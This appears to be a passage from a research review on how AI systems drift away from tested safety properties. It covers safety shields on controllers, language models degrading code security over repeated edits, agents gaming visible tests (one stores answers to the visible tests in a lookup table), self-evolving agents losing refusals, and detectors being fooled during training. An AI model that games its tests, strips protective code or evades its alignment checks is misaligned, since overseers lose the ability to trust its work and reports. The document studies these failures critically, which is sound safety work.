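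Brorholt and colleagues also found that raising the penalty for unsafe behaviour made unshielded controllers safer but did not guarantee safety. Training with strong penalties and no shield may therefore be the best preparation for running without one, but it cannot replace a shield where every violation matters. Training this way also means accepting violations during training, which is possible in a simulator but perhaps not on a factory floor.

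### Work from 2026

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained controllers that choose both an action and how long to hold it before checking the system again. They describe one experiment as removing the safety shield, but it appears to compare policies trained with a shield to policies trained without one. The shielded policies could wait 1.27 to 1.84 times as long between checks. This comparison measures how a shield affects training, but doesn't test what happens when a trained policy loses it.

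In Haroon and colleagues' hardest task, a simulation of a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), the trained policy never triggered the shield, even when the drone was 30% lighter or heavier than expected or when disturbances altered its thrust. Switching the shield off in those runs would therefore have changed nothing. Haroon and colleagues stress that this does not formally guarantee the same result in other conditions. During training, each shield intervention carried a penalty of 100 points, which was far larger relative to the other rewards than the penalty in the docking experiments. The larger penalty may have helped, but the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

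Counting how often a shield intervenes is therefore an easy check to run before removing it. In three-dimensional docking, penalised agents behind either simplex shield triggered almost no interventions, and they docked about as often without it. A high count is harder to interpret, because filters such as the explicit ASIF make small corrections early, including some the agent does not need. In two-dimensional docking, agents trained with a speed penalty and no shield triggered this filter about 135 times per run, yet they docked equally often with it on or off.

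TempestPy, a new Python library by Pranger and Könighofer, also makes it easier to test the same policy with and without a shield, because it adds the shield as a wrapper around a standard training environment. Their experiments compare shielded with unshielded training and do not test removing the shield after training. The library needs a model of the environment and can handle only small state spaces, so many larger systems would still have to run without such a shield.

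### From small control tasks to larger systems

All of these experiments are simulations, and most are very small. The policies in the docking experiments have two hidden layers of 64 units each, and some of Carr's grids have only about 300 possible states. Hamilton and colleagues argue that a trend that holds across their three tasks should also hold in more complex ones. But dependence shows no such trend. With the implicit simplex shield and a penalty, it was absent in the pendulum task, clear in two-dimensional docking and absent in three-dimensional docking.

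Findings about which algorithm suits shielded training don't transfer reliably, even between small tasks. Hamilton and colleagues found that PPO gained more from shielded training than soft actor-critic did. When Haroon and colleagues tried PPO on their pendulum task, it either settled on the shortest waiting time or kept triggering the shield, while soft actor-critic worked well.

The mechanism is likely to apply more widely than the numbers. It requires only a filter that changes what a system does and a training record that credits the result to the system's original choice. The same could happen to a language model if, during training, a filter rewrote its harmful answers and developers rewarded the model for the rewritten text. If they scored the original text instead, the harmful answers would count against the model and the problem should be smaller.

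Unlike shields, written safety instructions change what the model generates, so the reward goes to behaviour the model itself produced. We don't yet know whether the model would behave the same way without the instructions, and experiments with shields offer little basis for predicting this. To test it, researchers would need to train a model with the instructions, then compare its behaviour with and without them, alongside a control model that never had them.

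## Experiments on code that is optimised past its tests and reviews

Developers now ask language models to improve working programs repeatedly, often after a reviewer has approved only the first version. Some researchers start with secure code, have a model improve it many times and look for new vulnerabilities. Others show an agent only some of a program's tests, then compare the results on the visible and hidden tests.

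### Ten rounds of improvement

Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, set out to replicate an earlier experiment on C and Java programs. Researchers in that experiment vetted ten programs for security, then asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to improve each one for ten rounds with each of four kinds of prompt. This produced 40 chains of edits and 400 new versions. After five rounds, the number of critical vulnerabilities had risen by 37.6%. The average version had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the early rounds, 4.7 in the middle rounds and 6.2 in the late rounds.

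In one example, optimisation removed the bounds checks from code that allocates memory. These checks stop a program from writing outside the block it has reserved. Removing them saves a little time and doesn't change how the program handles ordinary input, so ordinary tests still pass. Every later round starts from the unprotected version, so the danger can grow for many rounds after the checks are removed. If a later edit gets a size slightly wrong, the program may overwrite other data, whereas the original would have stopped with an error.

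All 400 versions come from ten programs and one model, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with 24 short Python and Java programs, each with its own tests and security defences. They asked GPT-4o to add features, improve speed, harden security or simply make the code better, again for ten rounds. They counted vulnerabilities with Semgrep, a static analyser that searches source code for known risky patterns without running it. In 43.7% of the 96 chains of revisions, the last version had more vulnerabilities than the first.

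Chains ended worse most often when the request was for new features (52.8%). Even when the request was to harden security, 28.6% ended worse. Both figures are approximate, because each kind of request should have 24 chains and neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of chains.

### Does the average program get worse?

The share of chains that end worse is not enough to establish drift. If edits changed the number of vulnerabilities at random, a third of programs could get worse, a third could get better and a third could stay the same, leaving the average unchanged. Researchers therefore also need the average change, which Chen and colleagues report for three newer models. For these models, they counted only vulnerabilities of critical or high severity, and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, look for reliability problems such as unfinished functions.

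| Model | Chains with more serious vulnerabilities | Average change per program | Chains with more reliability problems | Average change per program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Nano | 10.5% | +0.13 | 42.5% | −0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.2% | −0.01 | 52.5% | +0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.2% | −0.13 | 46.9% | −0.29 |

The average number of serious vulnerabilities barely changed. Reliability problems increased in nearly half the chains, but the average rose only for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The difference from GPT-4o's 43.7% may come from better models, from leaving out minor vulnerabilities, or both.

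Agyekum and Santos also found that repeated repairs improved code on average but damaged it in a minority of cases. They had two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, write configuration files for cloud servers and storage. A checker then listed the errors and security faults, and the model tried to fix them, for up to five rounds. The share of security checks that passed rose from 73% to about 83%. But in 13.8% of the runs, at least one previously passing check failed after a later repair.

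Much of that 13.8% may come from how the checks were counted. A single check can apply to several parts of a configuration, such as two storage areas that both need encryption. If one part passes and the other fails, the check appears on both the passed and failed lists. When Agyekum and Santos counted only checks that went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere, the rate fell to 3.3%. This stricter count misses real damage to only one of the storage areas, so the true rate is probably between 3.3% and 13.8%. Repairs that broke something changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for the others. The models later undid 36.6% of the failures.

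Earlier studies of such repair loops reported the best score reached so far, which cannot fall even if the latest version is worse. Agyekum and Santos looked at each round separately and recommend stopping after the third. The pass rate was 83.1% after the third round, 83.4% after the fourth and 82.6% after the fifth. Cost is a stronger reason than safety to stop there, because the small dip may reflect which runs were left. A run ends once it passes every check, so the fifth round contains mostly difficult cases.

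### Using a scanner as the gate

Chen and colleagues tested several safeguards on GPT-5-Nano, including running a static analyser after every round and rejecting any change that increased its vulnerability count. They also looked for hidden degradation, meaning that the reviewing model found more security weaknesses at the end than at the start. The reviewing model took no part in accepting or rejecting changes.

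| Protection | Worse according to the scanner | Hidden degradation | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| Security advice in the prompt | 9.4% | 10.4% | 54,263 |
| Tests only | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Scanner only | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| Tests and scanner | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full four-part gate | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

The scanner missed the problems in these three cases because it looks for dangerous code, and the edits mostly removed protective code. When asked to simplify some code, the model deleted a function that validated user input. The database queries were still written in a safe style, so they triggered no rule. When asked to improve performance, it replaced specific error handling with a block that silently ignores every error. When asked for an administrator shortcut, it added a route that skipped the permission check.

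Chen and colleagues suggest that the scanner made hidden degradation worse because the model treated a clean scan as a sign of safety and attempted larger rewrites. Their figures don't support this, because the model changed about as many lines with the scanner as without it. The increase from 12.5% to 20.8% may also be due to chance, since it represents only eight more chains out of 96. Adding tests to the scanner brought the rate back to 12.5%, which would be odd if scanning encouraged riskier edits. The safer conclusion is that the scanner-only gate kept the number of faults it could count from rising but gave no protection against others.

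### A gate with four parts

The system that Chen and colleagues propose starts by finding the parts of a program that protect it, which they call anchors. It looks for telling function names, such as those beginning with "validate", and for familiar defensive patterns. It also traces how user input reaches sensitive operations, so that it can find protective functions with unusual names. The model then proposes a change, and the gate accepts it only if

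1. the program passes all its tests,
2. the scanner finds no more serious vulnerabilities than before,
3. the change stays within a size limit, and
4. the important anchors are still in place.

If the change fails, the system returns the reason to the model and lets it try again. After too many failures, the system keeps the old version and moves on to the next request.

Chen and colleagues report that the gate achieved 100% "safety monotonicity", meaning that the number of vulnerabilities never rose from one round to the next. But this result follows from the second condition. Let V(P) be the scanner's count for program P. The gate accepts a new version P′ only if V(P′) ≤ V(P), and otherwise keeps P, for which the count is unchanged. So after n rounds,

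$$V(P_n) \le V(P_{n-1}) \le \dots \le V(P_0).$$

This would be true even if the model's output were random, and a gate that rejected every change would also score 100%. The scanner-only gate scored 100% too, although a fifth of its chains had hidden degradation. Because the rule compares totals, it allows one serious vulnerability to replace another.

The fall in hidden degradation to 2.1% is better evidence, because the acceptance rule does not guarantee it. Two chains in 96 had hidden degradation, compared with 12 without protection, and a difference that large is unlikely to be luck. Still, the anchors and the reviewer check for similar things, including missing defences and weakened error handling, so the test favours the gate. It is also unclear how much the anchors contributed, because Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time but, for those trials, reported the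 scanner's results and not the rate of hidden degradation. The closest comparison is the gate with only tests and a scanner, but it lacks the size limit and the feedback from failed attempts as well as the anchors.

The gate rejected 38.9% of proposed changes, and the protected system completed 77.1% of the requests, whereas the unprotected model completed all of them. Retries succeeded more often with the record of earlier failures (52.7%) than without it (23.2%).

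Two features could let drift back in over a long run. The size limit applies to each round, so many small edits can add up to a complete rewrite. The system also lowers an anchor's priority if changes keep violating it and the gate eventually accepts one. That makes sense when the anchor was a mistake, but repeated violations can also weaken a valid constraint. A fixed list of protected code, taken from the version that people reviewed, would avoid this but would make legitimate redesign harder. Formal proof of every new version would be a stronger gate, though only for the properties in the specification.

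### When repeated feedback helps

Other experiments found that iteration makes code more secure. In *Secure Code Generation at Scale with Reflexion*, Datta, Aljohani and Do (2025) gave five open models 1,404 programming tasks in eight languages. After each attempt, a detector reported the security faults it recognised, and the model revised its code. The share of secure programs rose from 70.7% to 79.4% over three rounds, with most of the gain in the first. But the same detector guided the revisions and scored them, so the result may overstate the improvement.

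Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, used more independent checks. They asked five coding assistants to build login systems, then reviewed the code by hand and attacked the running programs. Results were best when they gave an assistant a list of official US security guidelines and asked it to compare its code with the list and fix the gaps. The assistants did this only once, so the study supports a first round of correction but provides little evidence about later rounds.

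In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) tested how well a scanner's approval indicates that code is secure. They used scanners to guide models, then judged security in other ways, such as by attacking the finished program. On one set of 73 tasks, they made 12 comparisons between scanner-guided and ordinary code. The share of programs that worked and raised no alerts rose significantly in all 12 comparisons, but the share that worked and were secure rose significantly in only two.

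Both came from the most capable model, DeepSeek-V4.1-flash. With one repair loop, its share of working programs without alerts rose from 10.0% to 53.9%, while its share of working, secure programs rose from 52.5% to 66.2%, a gain less than a third as large. Asking the model to criticise its own code, without a scanner, brought the share of working, secure programs to 63.5%. Another language model judged security on these tasks, and two human experts agreed on only 66% of a sample of 50 programs, so the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

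In another set of tasks, models had to write a server that other machines could reach. A scanner rule flags the network setting this requires as a risk. The models removed the setting in 79 of 83 cases, even though their instructions said to put the task first. Under one repair loop, the share of DeepSeek's servers that worked fell from 65.9% to 2.4%. Successful attacks fell from 32.1% to zero because attackers couldn't reach the servers either, so a developer who looked only at alerts and attacks would have seen an improvement.

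Iterative methods also have an advantage over a single attempt because they use more computing time. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) compared ten techniques at equal numbers of model calls, including best-of-n sampling with a ranking that gave weight to a static analyser. Feeding the analyser's warnings back to the model beat best-of-n sampling only on the analyser's own count of issues. A separate judge rated the resulting code lower on all four models.

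For two models, Kadam found that picking the best of several programs also led to worse performance on hidden tests as the number of candidates grew, much like the decline Gao and colleagues saw with reward models. The benchmark may partly explain this, because its problems had probably appeared in the models' training data. On problems from programming contests held after training ended, no technique clearly raised or lowered correctness.

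### Programs that agents keep extending

Growth can harm more than a program's security. In *SlopCodeBench* (2026), Orlanski, Roy and colleagues had coding agents build programs and then extend them several times as the requirements changed. One task began as a search tool for Python files and later had to handle other languages and more complex patterns. The agents never saw the tests. The researchers measured how much of the code was redundant and how much of its complexity was concentrated in a few large functions.

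Redundancy rose in 75.5% of the runs and the concentration of complexity rose in 77%. Some increase is natural because each stage added features. Human projects also grow, but the 473 open-source projects that Orlanski and colleagues examined deteriorated less often and by smaller amounts. The comparison is rough because one stage of a task may contain more new work than a typical step in a project's history.

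Instructions to write clean code gave the agents a better start but did not slow the decline. The best of the 15 models, GPT 5.5, met all the requirements at only 14.8% of the stages. The figure is low partly because the tests for each stage include all the earlier ones, so an early mistake keeps counting against the agent.

### Visible tests and held-out tests

When an agent writes more code than anyone can read, developers often rely on whether it passes the tests. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measure how far this can mislead them. Their benchmark has 30 programming tasks, from a program that reads a common data format to an operating system kernel. The agent receives a written specification and a set of visible tests, and can run those tests as often as it likes. It never sees the held-out tests. The researchers define the gap as

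$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{held-out}},$$

where each s is the share of tests passed. A program that passes 95% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out ones has a gap of 35 percentage points.

The visible tests mostly check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check separately whether it can join two tables, group the results and filter the groups, and a held-out test might use all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests. The held-out score stays informative as long as nobody uses it to choose between versions.

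In about 2,000 runs with agents including Codex and Claude Code, nearly all visible scores were close to perfect, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap tended to be larger for larger programs. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the gap's 90th percentile, the value that only one run in ten exceeds. It rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, or about 50 points from the smallest task (1,500 lines) to the largest (110,000 lines).

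The relationship is loose, and size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). It may also have less to do with size than with how thinly the tests cover the program. The short tasks average 53 visible tests for about 5,000 lines of reference code, or roughly ten per thousand lines. The long tasks average 54 for about 46,000 lines, or roughly one per thousand. Giving the large tasks proportionally more tests could separate the two explanations.

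### More searching does not close the gap

A large gap at the end of a run may have been there since the first version, so Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at each step to see whether the program had drifted. They used three search methods, including one that repeatedly revises a single program and one that explores several branches and builds on the version with the best visible score. Longer searches did not reliably reduce the gap. Codex and Claude Code began with fairly small gaps that grew later in the search, and the worst cases often became more severe.

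In one run, an agent had to write a compiler, which translates programs into instructions a machine can run. One attempt produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. In another attempt, the agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the answers in a table of 2,900 lines. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The search selected the table because it compared attempts by their scores on the visible tests.

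In that run the held-out score fell from 43% to zero, which is a clear case of overoptimisation. But the gap between the visible and held-out scores can also grow while a program improves. If the visible score rises from 60% to 95% and the held-out score rises from 50% to 60%, the gap grows from 10 to 35 points. The step-by-step results report the gap and not the held-out score by itself, so we can't tell from them how often more searching made programs worse.

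An earlier study by the same researchers, included with the benchmark, measured the gap between visible and hidden scores over 100 steps. Three models optimised small GPU programs for speed. The visible score was each program's speed by itself, and the hidden score was the speed of training a whole neural network with it. The share of tasks with a better visible score exceeded the share with a better hidden score by 26.4 percentage points after ten steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

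The researchers call every case with a visible gain and no hidden gain reward hacking, which seems too broad. If a small program takes 1% of the training time, making it twice as fast shortens training by only 0.5%, and random variation in the measurements could easily hide that. The growing difference shows that visible speed became a worse guide to the result people wanted, but it doesn't show that the models were cheating.

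Asking the models to review their own progress for signs of cheating reduced the share of such cases on these tasks from 78.5% to about 60% in two of the four settings tried. But on another set of tasks, one of those two settings raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%.

### Gaming the tests or failing the task

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking because, they argue, the held-out tests require nothing new. But an honest agent could also have a gap if it can build individual features and struggles to make them work together. Suppose every feature passes its own test, and any two features work together correctly with probability 0.8. A test that combines three features involves three pairs, so if the pairs are independent, the program passes it with probability 0.8³, or about 0.51. The gap is then 49 points, even though the agent never tried to exploit the tests. Larger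 programs have more features that can interfere with one another, so interference could also explain why the gap grows with program size.

Several results fit this explanation. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as expected if the gap mostly measures skill. When Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many programs whose features worked separately but not together. Time may have mattered too. Each step was limited to 10 minutes, or 20 for compilers, and a search usually took two to four hours, which is not long for a program whose reference version has tens of thousands of lines.

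For comparison, the benchmark also includes a compiler of 186,000 lines that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision. Its developers had never used the benchmark's visible tests, so the code could not have been written to game them. It passed 97.8% of them and 83.3% of the held-out tests, a gap of 14.5 points. Most of its failures came from accepting invalid programs, because the tests used in its development contained only valid ones. The median gap for agents working alone on the same task was 55 points. Some of the difference between the two gaps must come from lower skill or less time, so it does not measure gaming either.

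Giving the agents harder visible tests helps to show whether the gap reflects their skill or their incentives. On one database task, adding tests that combined features reduced the gap from 35 points to 9. The agent could evidently do the work, and had neglected it because no visible test required it. On the compiler task, more tests widened the gap by 25 points, which looks more like a lack of ability. The cause therefore seems to depend on the task.

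*Building to the Test* (2026) ran a cleaner experiment, giving the same agents the same tasks with and without access to the tests. The tasks asked for a software library, a set of functions for other programs to use. The agents built an incomplete library when they had no access, but when they had it, they put the required behaviour into a throwaway demonstration program that passed the tests and left the library unused or missing. Lack of skill explains the incomplete library better than it explains the second result, because the agents changed what they built when they could measure it against the tests.

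Visible tests can lead a model to overfit, but they can also help it write correct fixes. *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025) took 220 attempted bug fixes that failed visible tests and let a model revise them. After revision, 22 passed the visible tests, but 14 of those failed the hidden tests. When the researchers withheld the visible tests from the model and told it only whether it had passed, fewer fixes passed those tests, and slightly fewer passed the hidden tests.

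The size of a gap gives some indication of its cause. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks. Most runs did at least slightly worse on held-out data, but the median gap was much larger for runs that a judge labelled as reward hacking. The judge had access to the held-out scores, though, so its labels were bound to agree with the gaps to some extent.

Reading the code and the record of how the agent wrote it gives more direct evidence. *AgentSWE* (2026) did this for coding agents that had to build or improve other agents. In 14 of 25 runs meant to improve an existing agent's performance, the researchers found code fitted to the cases the builder could see. They also found signs that builders were sometimes unable to meet a requirement. In eight of ten editing runs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the final program still violated a requirement that the feedback had named.

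## Studies of agents that keep changing after their safety test

The coding agents in those experiments changed programs but stayed the same themselves. Self-evolving agents also change themselves, usually to complete more tasks or earn better ratings, and they may lose the safe behaviour they showed when tested.

### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

An AI system is aligned if its goals and behaviour match what its developers intend. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal (2025) discuss what they call the Alignment Drift Hypothesis. It holds that an aligned system will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers keep selecting for alignment using fixed, unreliable measures.

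Clymer and colleagues compare an aligned system to a warm pot in a cold room. The pot cools because random motion spreads its heat, and heat can be spread out in far more ways than it can be concentrated in the pot. Similarly, only a small share of possible systems is aligned, so random changes to weights or memory should tend to lead away from alignment. A burner keeps the pot warm only until its gas runs out. Selection for alignment may also run out, just as training against a fixed reward model eventually exposes flaws in that model. They admit that this last parallel is probably a coincidence.

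They also raise an objection. Developers correct the misalignment they notice, so a misaligned system can last only if it hides its misalignment. But such systems are also rare, so it's unclear why drift should lead to them. One possible answer is a counting argument, which says that many more goals are compatible with hidden misalignment than with alignment. For this to cause drift, three things must be true:

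1. Systems with hidden misalignment take up much more of the space of possible weights than aligned ones.
2. Training can move from an aligned system to a misaligned one without passing through systems that perform worse.
3. Long training tends to end in the larger regions, wherever it starts.

Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims.

### Two simple models of drift

The first model simulates 10,000 agents, all aligned at the start. Each agent has a fixed probability of becoming misaligned at each step, and some cannot be detected once misaligned. Developers remove the misaligned agents they can detect and replace them with aligned ones, whose properties come from the current population. The aligned share falls roughly with the logarithm of the number of steps, so about as many aligned agents are lost between steps 10 and 100 as between 100 and 1,000.

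The decline slows because agents that drift quickly also get caught quickly. If drift probabilities start out spread evenly between 0 and 1, the agents still aligned after t steps have an average drift probability of about 1/t, and the sum of 1/t grows like log t. If very stable agents are rarer, with the number of agents at each drift probability proportional to that probability, the average is about 2/t, and more agents become misaligned before the decline levels off. The simulation was sensitive to this starting mix, so we can't tell from the logarithmic shape whether serious drift would take weeks or centuries.

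The second model has four numbers that training adjusts. They are the system's capability c, its alignment a, and the bias b and noise v of a detector that measures alignment. Training minimises the loss

$$-\Big(c + \min\big(1,\ (a+b)\,z\big) - k\,a\Big).$$

Here z is a random number with mean 1 and a spread that depends on v. The number k is usually zero, but occasionally it is slightly positive and moves the system a little away from alignment.

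The detector's reading depends on the sum a + b, so training can improve it by raising either. Suppose there is no noise, the reading is at its maximum of 1, and a nudge lowers a by 0.01. The reading drops to 0.99, and plain gradient descent restores it by raising a and b by about 0.005 each. This reverses only half of the fall in a, and the higher b makes the detector overstate alignment slightly more. After 100 such nudges, a has fallen by 0.5 and the detector still reads 1. Noise also raises the bias b, even if the system is perfectly aligned, because training responds to readings that fall below 1 by chance.

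This happens because the developers train on the detector's reading. If they only used the detector to check the finished system, training would not favour a higher b. Clymer and colleagues also found that alignment survived if they penalised bias. The penalty represents a detector that relies on the same internal features the system needs for its work, so fooling it would make the system less capable. A commenter on the post argued that developers should aim for detectors with this property.

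### Reasons to doubt the hypothesis

Clymer and colleagues think the hypothesis is probably false for current language model agents. For more powerful systems, they guess that either the hypothesis will prove wrong or the drift will be too slow to matter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was not trained to be honest or harmless, so it should have been especially likely to drift, but its written reasoning looked mostly benign. Most of the misalignment they had seen resembled characters from the training text or behaviour that training had rewarded, rather than goals that a model had stumbled upon.

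Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on harmless data can remove its safety training. In other work, training against a lie detector made the detector less effective.

Their own experiment was inconclusive. They fine-tuned two models on ordinary instructions that neither rewarded nor discouraged alignment. They then gave the models dilemmas, such as whether to write misleading arguments against a law requiring off-switches for AI. Llama 3 70B barely changed. GPT-4o mini became more misaligned and then less so, which doesn't fit the hypothesis.

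One commenter argued that breaking a model's fine-tuning should return it to the behaviour of the underlying text predictor, which might be incoherent but would probably not pursue a bad goal. The commenter added that if rewards for completing tasks do produce a coherent bad goal, that is ordinary training on the wrong objective, not drift. The distinction matters for explaining the failure, but it matters less to an engineer whose system passed its safety test before that training began. Another commenter suspected that misalignment grows with a model's capabilities, not with the amount of fine-tuning.

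### Changes to weights, memory, tools and workflow

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested agents before and after the agents changed themselves. They divided an agent into model weights, memory, tools and workflow, meaning how it arranges calls to the model and combines the answers. They called updates that lead to undesirable or harmful results "misevolution".

The table shows how two agents responded to requests for harmful code. The first had accumulated memories and the second had optimised its workflow. The last column shows the effect of adding a short safety instruction to the prompt.

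| | Before | After the agent changed | With the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory: refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory: produced harmful code | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow: produced harmful code | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

One agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked on software bugs for three rounds and summarised the strategies it had learned. Its weights never changed, but with those summaries in its prompt, its refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 45 percentage points. In a quarter of cases it neither refused nor succeeded in writing harmful code, so the fall in refusals was larger than the rise in harmful code. Adding an instruction to treat its memories as references and make its own decisions restored 12.5 of the 45 points.

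The second agent tried different workflows for 20 rounds to improve its score on programming problems. The winning workflow generated three answers and combined them, favouring detailed ones. If each answer independently had a 0.363 probability of being a refusal, and the agent refused only when all three were refusals, its refusal rate would be 0.363³, or about 4.8%. Shao and colleagues measured 5.6%. Real answers to the same request are probably not independent, so the close match may be partly luck. Still, the calculation shows how a harmless-looking step can remove most refusals without making the model any more willing to write harmful code.

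Shao and colleagues studied changes to the weights using a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. They tested safety every ten steps for 200 steps and found that it gradually declined. Safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its starting level. That model was a base model, which has not been through the later training that normally teaches refusals, so it had little safety training to lose. A clearer example is an agent that operates a computer, which refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training itself but did neither afterwards.

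Safety can also decline suddenly. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent that remembered its past conversations and the ratings it received. Its behaviour on ten test queries was stable until round 60, when it became unsafe, so a safety review at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Shortly before the change, the agent had received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund and concluded that refunds lead to good ratings. Customer ratings were the proxy objective, and one misleading high rating was enough to change the agent's behaviour.

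The results for tools are weaker evidence of drift. On average, eight models created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases. But models also write insecure code from scratch, so we can't tell from this figure alone how much reuse contributes. The agents also accepted almost all of the downloaded tools in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. This is a serious weakness, but an unchanged agent could have it too.

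### Learning from harmless tasks

In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the team that wrote *SpecBench*) looked more closely at memory. Their agents completed harmless tasks on websites or in a simulated household, stored what they had learned, and retrieved up to three relevant notes for each new task, while the model weights stayed fixed. When the memory came from a completed set of harmless tasks, all seven models carried out harmful requests more often on all three safety benchmarks.

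Long prompts can also change a model's behaviour, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the notes with extra system instructions of the same average length. The table shows the percentage of harmful browser tasks each agent carried out on a 100-task benchmark. In these tests, the agents had built up their memory while working.

| Model | No experience | With experience | Longer instructions instead |
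|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 |

Length explains little of the increase, so the content of the notes must matter. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards action. Notes from harmless tasks describe how to finish a job but contain no examples of declining one. The agents became less safe when they retrieved more notes at a time.

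Part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than weaker safety. Annotators examined cases in which the notes turned a safe response into an unsafe one. In some, the agent had previously failed only because its output was in the wrong format, which the notes corrected. These made up at most 17% of the cases on the browser benchmark, but between 18% and 39% on the household tasks. Here the agent had been safe only because it was incompetent, so the notes did not weaken any safe behaviour, but the harm it can now do is just as real.

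In the household tests, the rate of harmful actions rose early and then levelled off. In the longest run, which lasted more than 800 steps and used only Qwen3-32B, the rate rose from about 52% to just over 55%. The agents retrieve only a few notes at a time, so most of the effect may appear once their memory holds a few relevant ones. However, no model returned to its original level of safety.

Zhao and colleagues also let agents store experience from harmful tasks. Memories of refusing such tasks limited the decline in safety, but GPT-4o then completed fewer harmless web tasks, apparently because it refused too often. Developers who add refusals to an agent's memory therefore need to test the agent on both harmful and harmless tasks.

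### A benchmark that searches for failures

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, September 2026) gives the same tests to agents that have changed themselves and to paired agents that have not. The agent is a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's emails, calendar, finances and other records. Each of the benchmark's 48 sequences has five ordinary tasks, during which the agent receives feedback and can update itself, followed by five safety tests with updates switched off. Depending on the sequence, the agent can change its standing instructions, its memory procedures or its tools.

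The updates made by three recent models (Kimi K2.5, Grok 4.3 and GPT 5.6 Luna) often helped. The agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, compared with 35.7% for the paired agents. But they failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while the paired agents failed none. In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request instead of by default. In others, agents turned a rule that suited one task into a rule for all future tasks.

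Das and colleagues deliberately searched for failures, so their 44% failure rate does not estimate how often such agents fail in ordinary use. They first selected safety tests that the unchanged agent passed. An automatic optimiser then rewrote each test up to five times, searching for a version that the changed agent failed and the unchanged one passed. The unchanged agents' perfect record therefore results largely from how the tests were selected.

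A fairer comparison includes every version that the search produced. The changed agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32%), and the unchanged agents failed 833 (24%). This 8-point gap is much smaller than the 44-point gap, and may still be too large because the optimiser was steering towards tests that separated the two groups. The experiment shows that realistic feedback can lead an agent to make a lasting change that later causes harm, without anyone attacking it, but not how often this happens.

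Some proposals would let an agent modify itself only with a proof that the new version is safe. The agents in *SEABench* had no such requirement, and for a personal assistant it would be hard even to state what the proof should show.

### Monitoring the agent's reasoning

Das and colleagues also read what Kimi K2.5 wrote while working through its tasks. They looked for risks such as an unsupported claim or a plan to share private information, and noted whether the agent corrected them. The changed agents left 47% of these risks unresolved, compared with 28% for the unchanged agents.

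A monitor built on this difference uses two classifiers to flag suspicious reasoning, and a language model then checks whether the risk is still present. On 192 records kept for testing, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harmful outputs when the agent had changed its instructions or memory, but only 55% when it had changed its tools. An agent can reason sensibly and still cause harm if the tool it uses is faulty.

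False alarms would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where harmful outputs should be much rarer than in this test. If 1 output in 100 were harmful and the monitor's error rates stayed the same, the monitor would raise about 14 false alarms for every harmful output it caught. The monitor also needs the full reasoning, so Das and colleagues couldn't test it on Grok 4.3, whose developer encrypts the reasoning and provides only a summary.

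### Goal drift within one long run

Goal drift within a single run helps to explain how an agent's record of past actions can weaken the effect of its instructions, though it isn't strictly proxy objective drift because nothing is optimising the agent.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, had four models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The instructions told each agent either to maximise profits or to minimise carbon emissions. The agents then received emails and news articles in favour of the other goal, but no order to adopt it. The drift score measures how much this pressure reduced the share of its budget that an agent invested in line with its assigned goal. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

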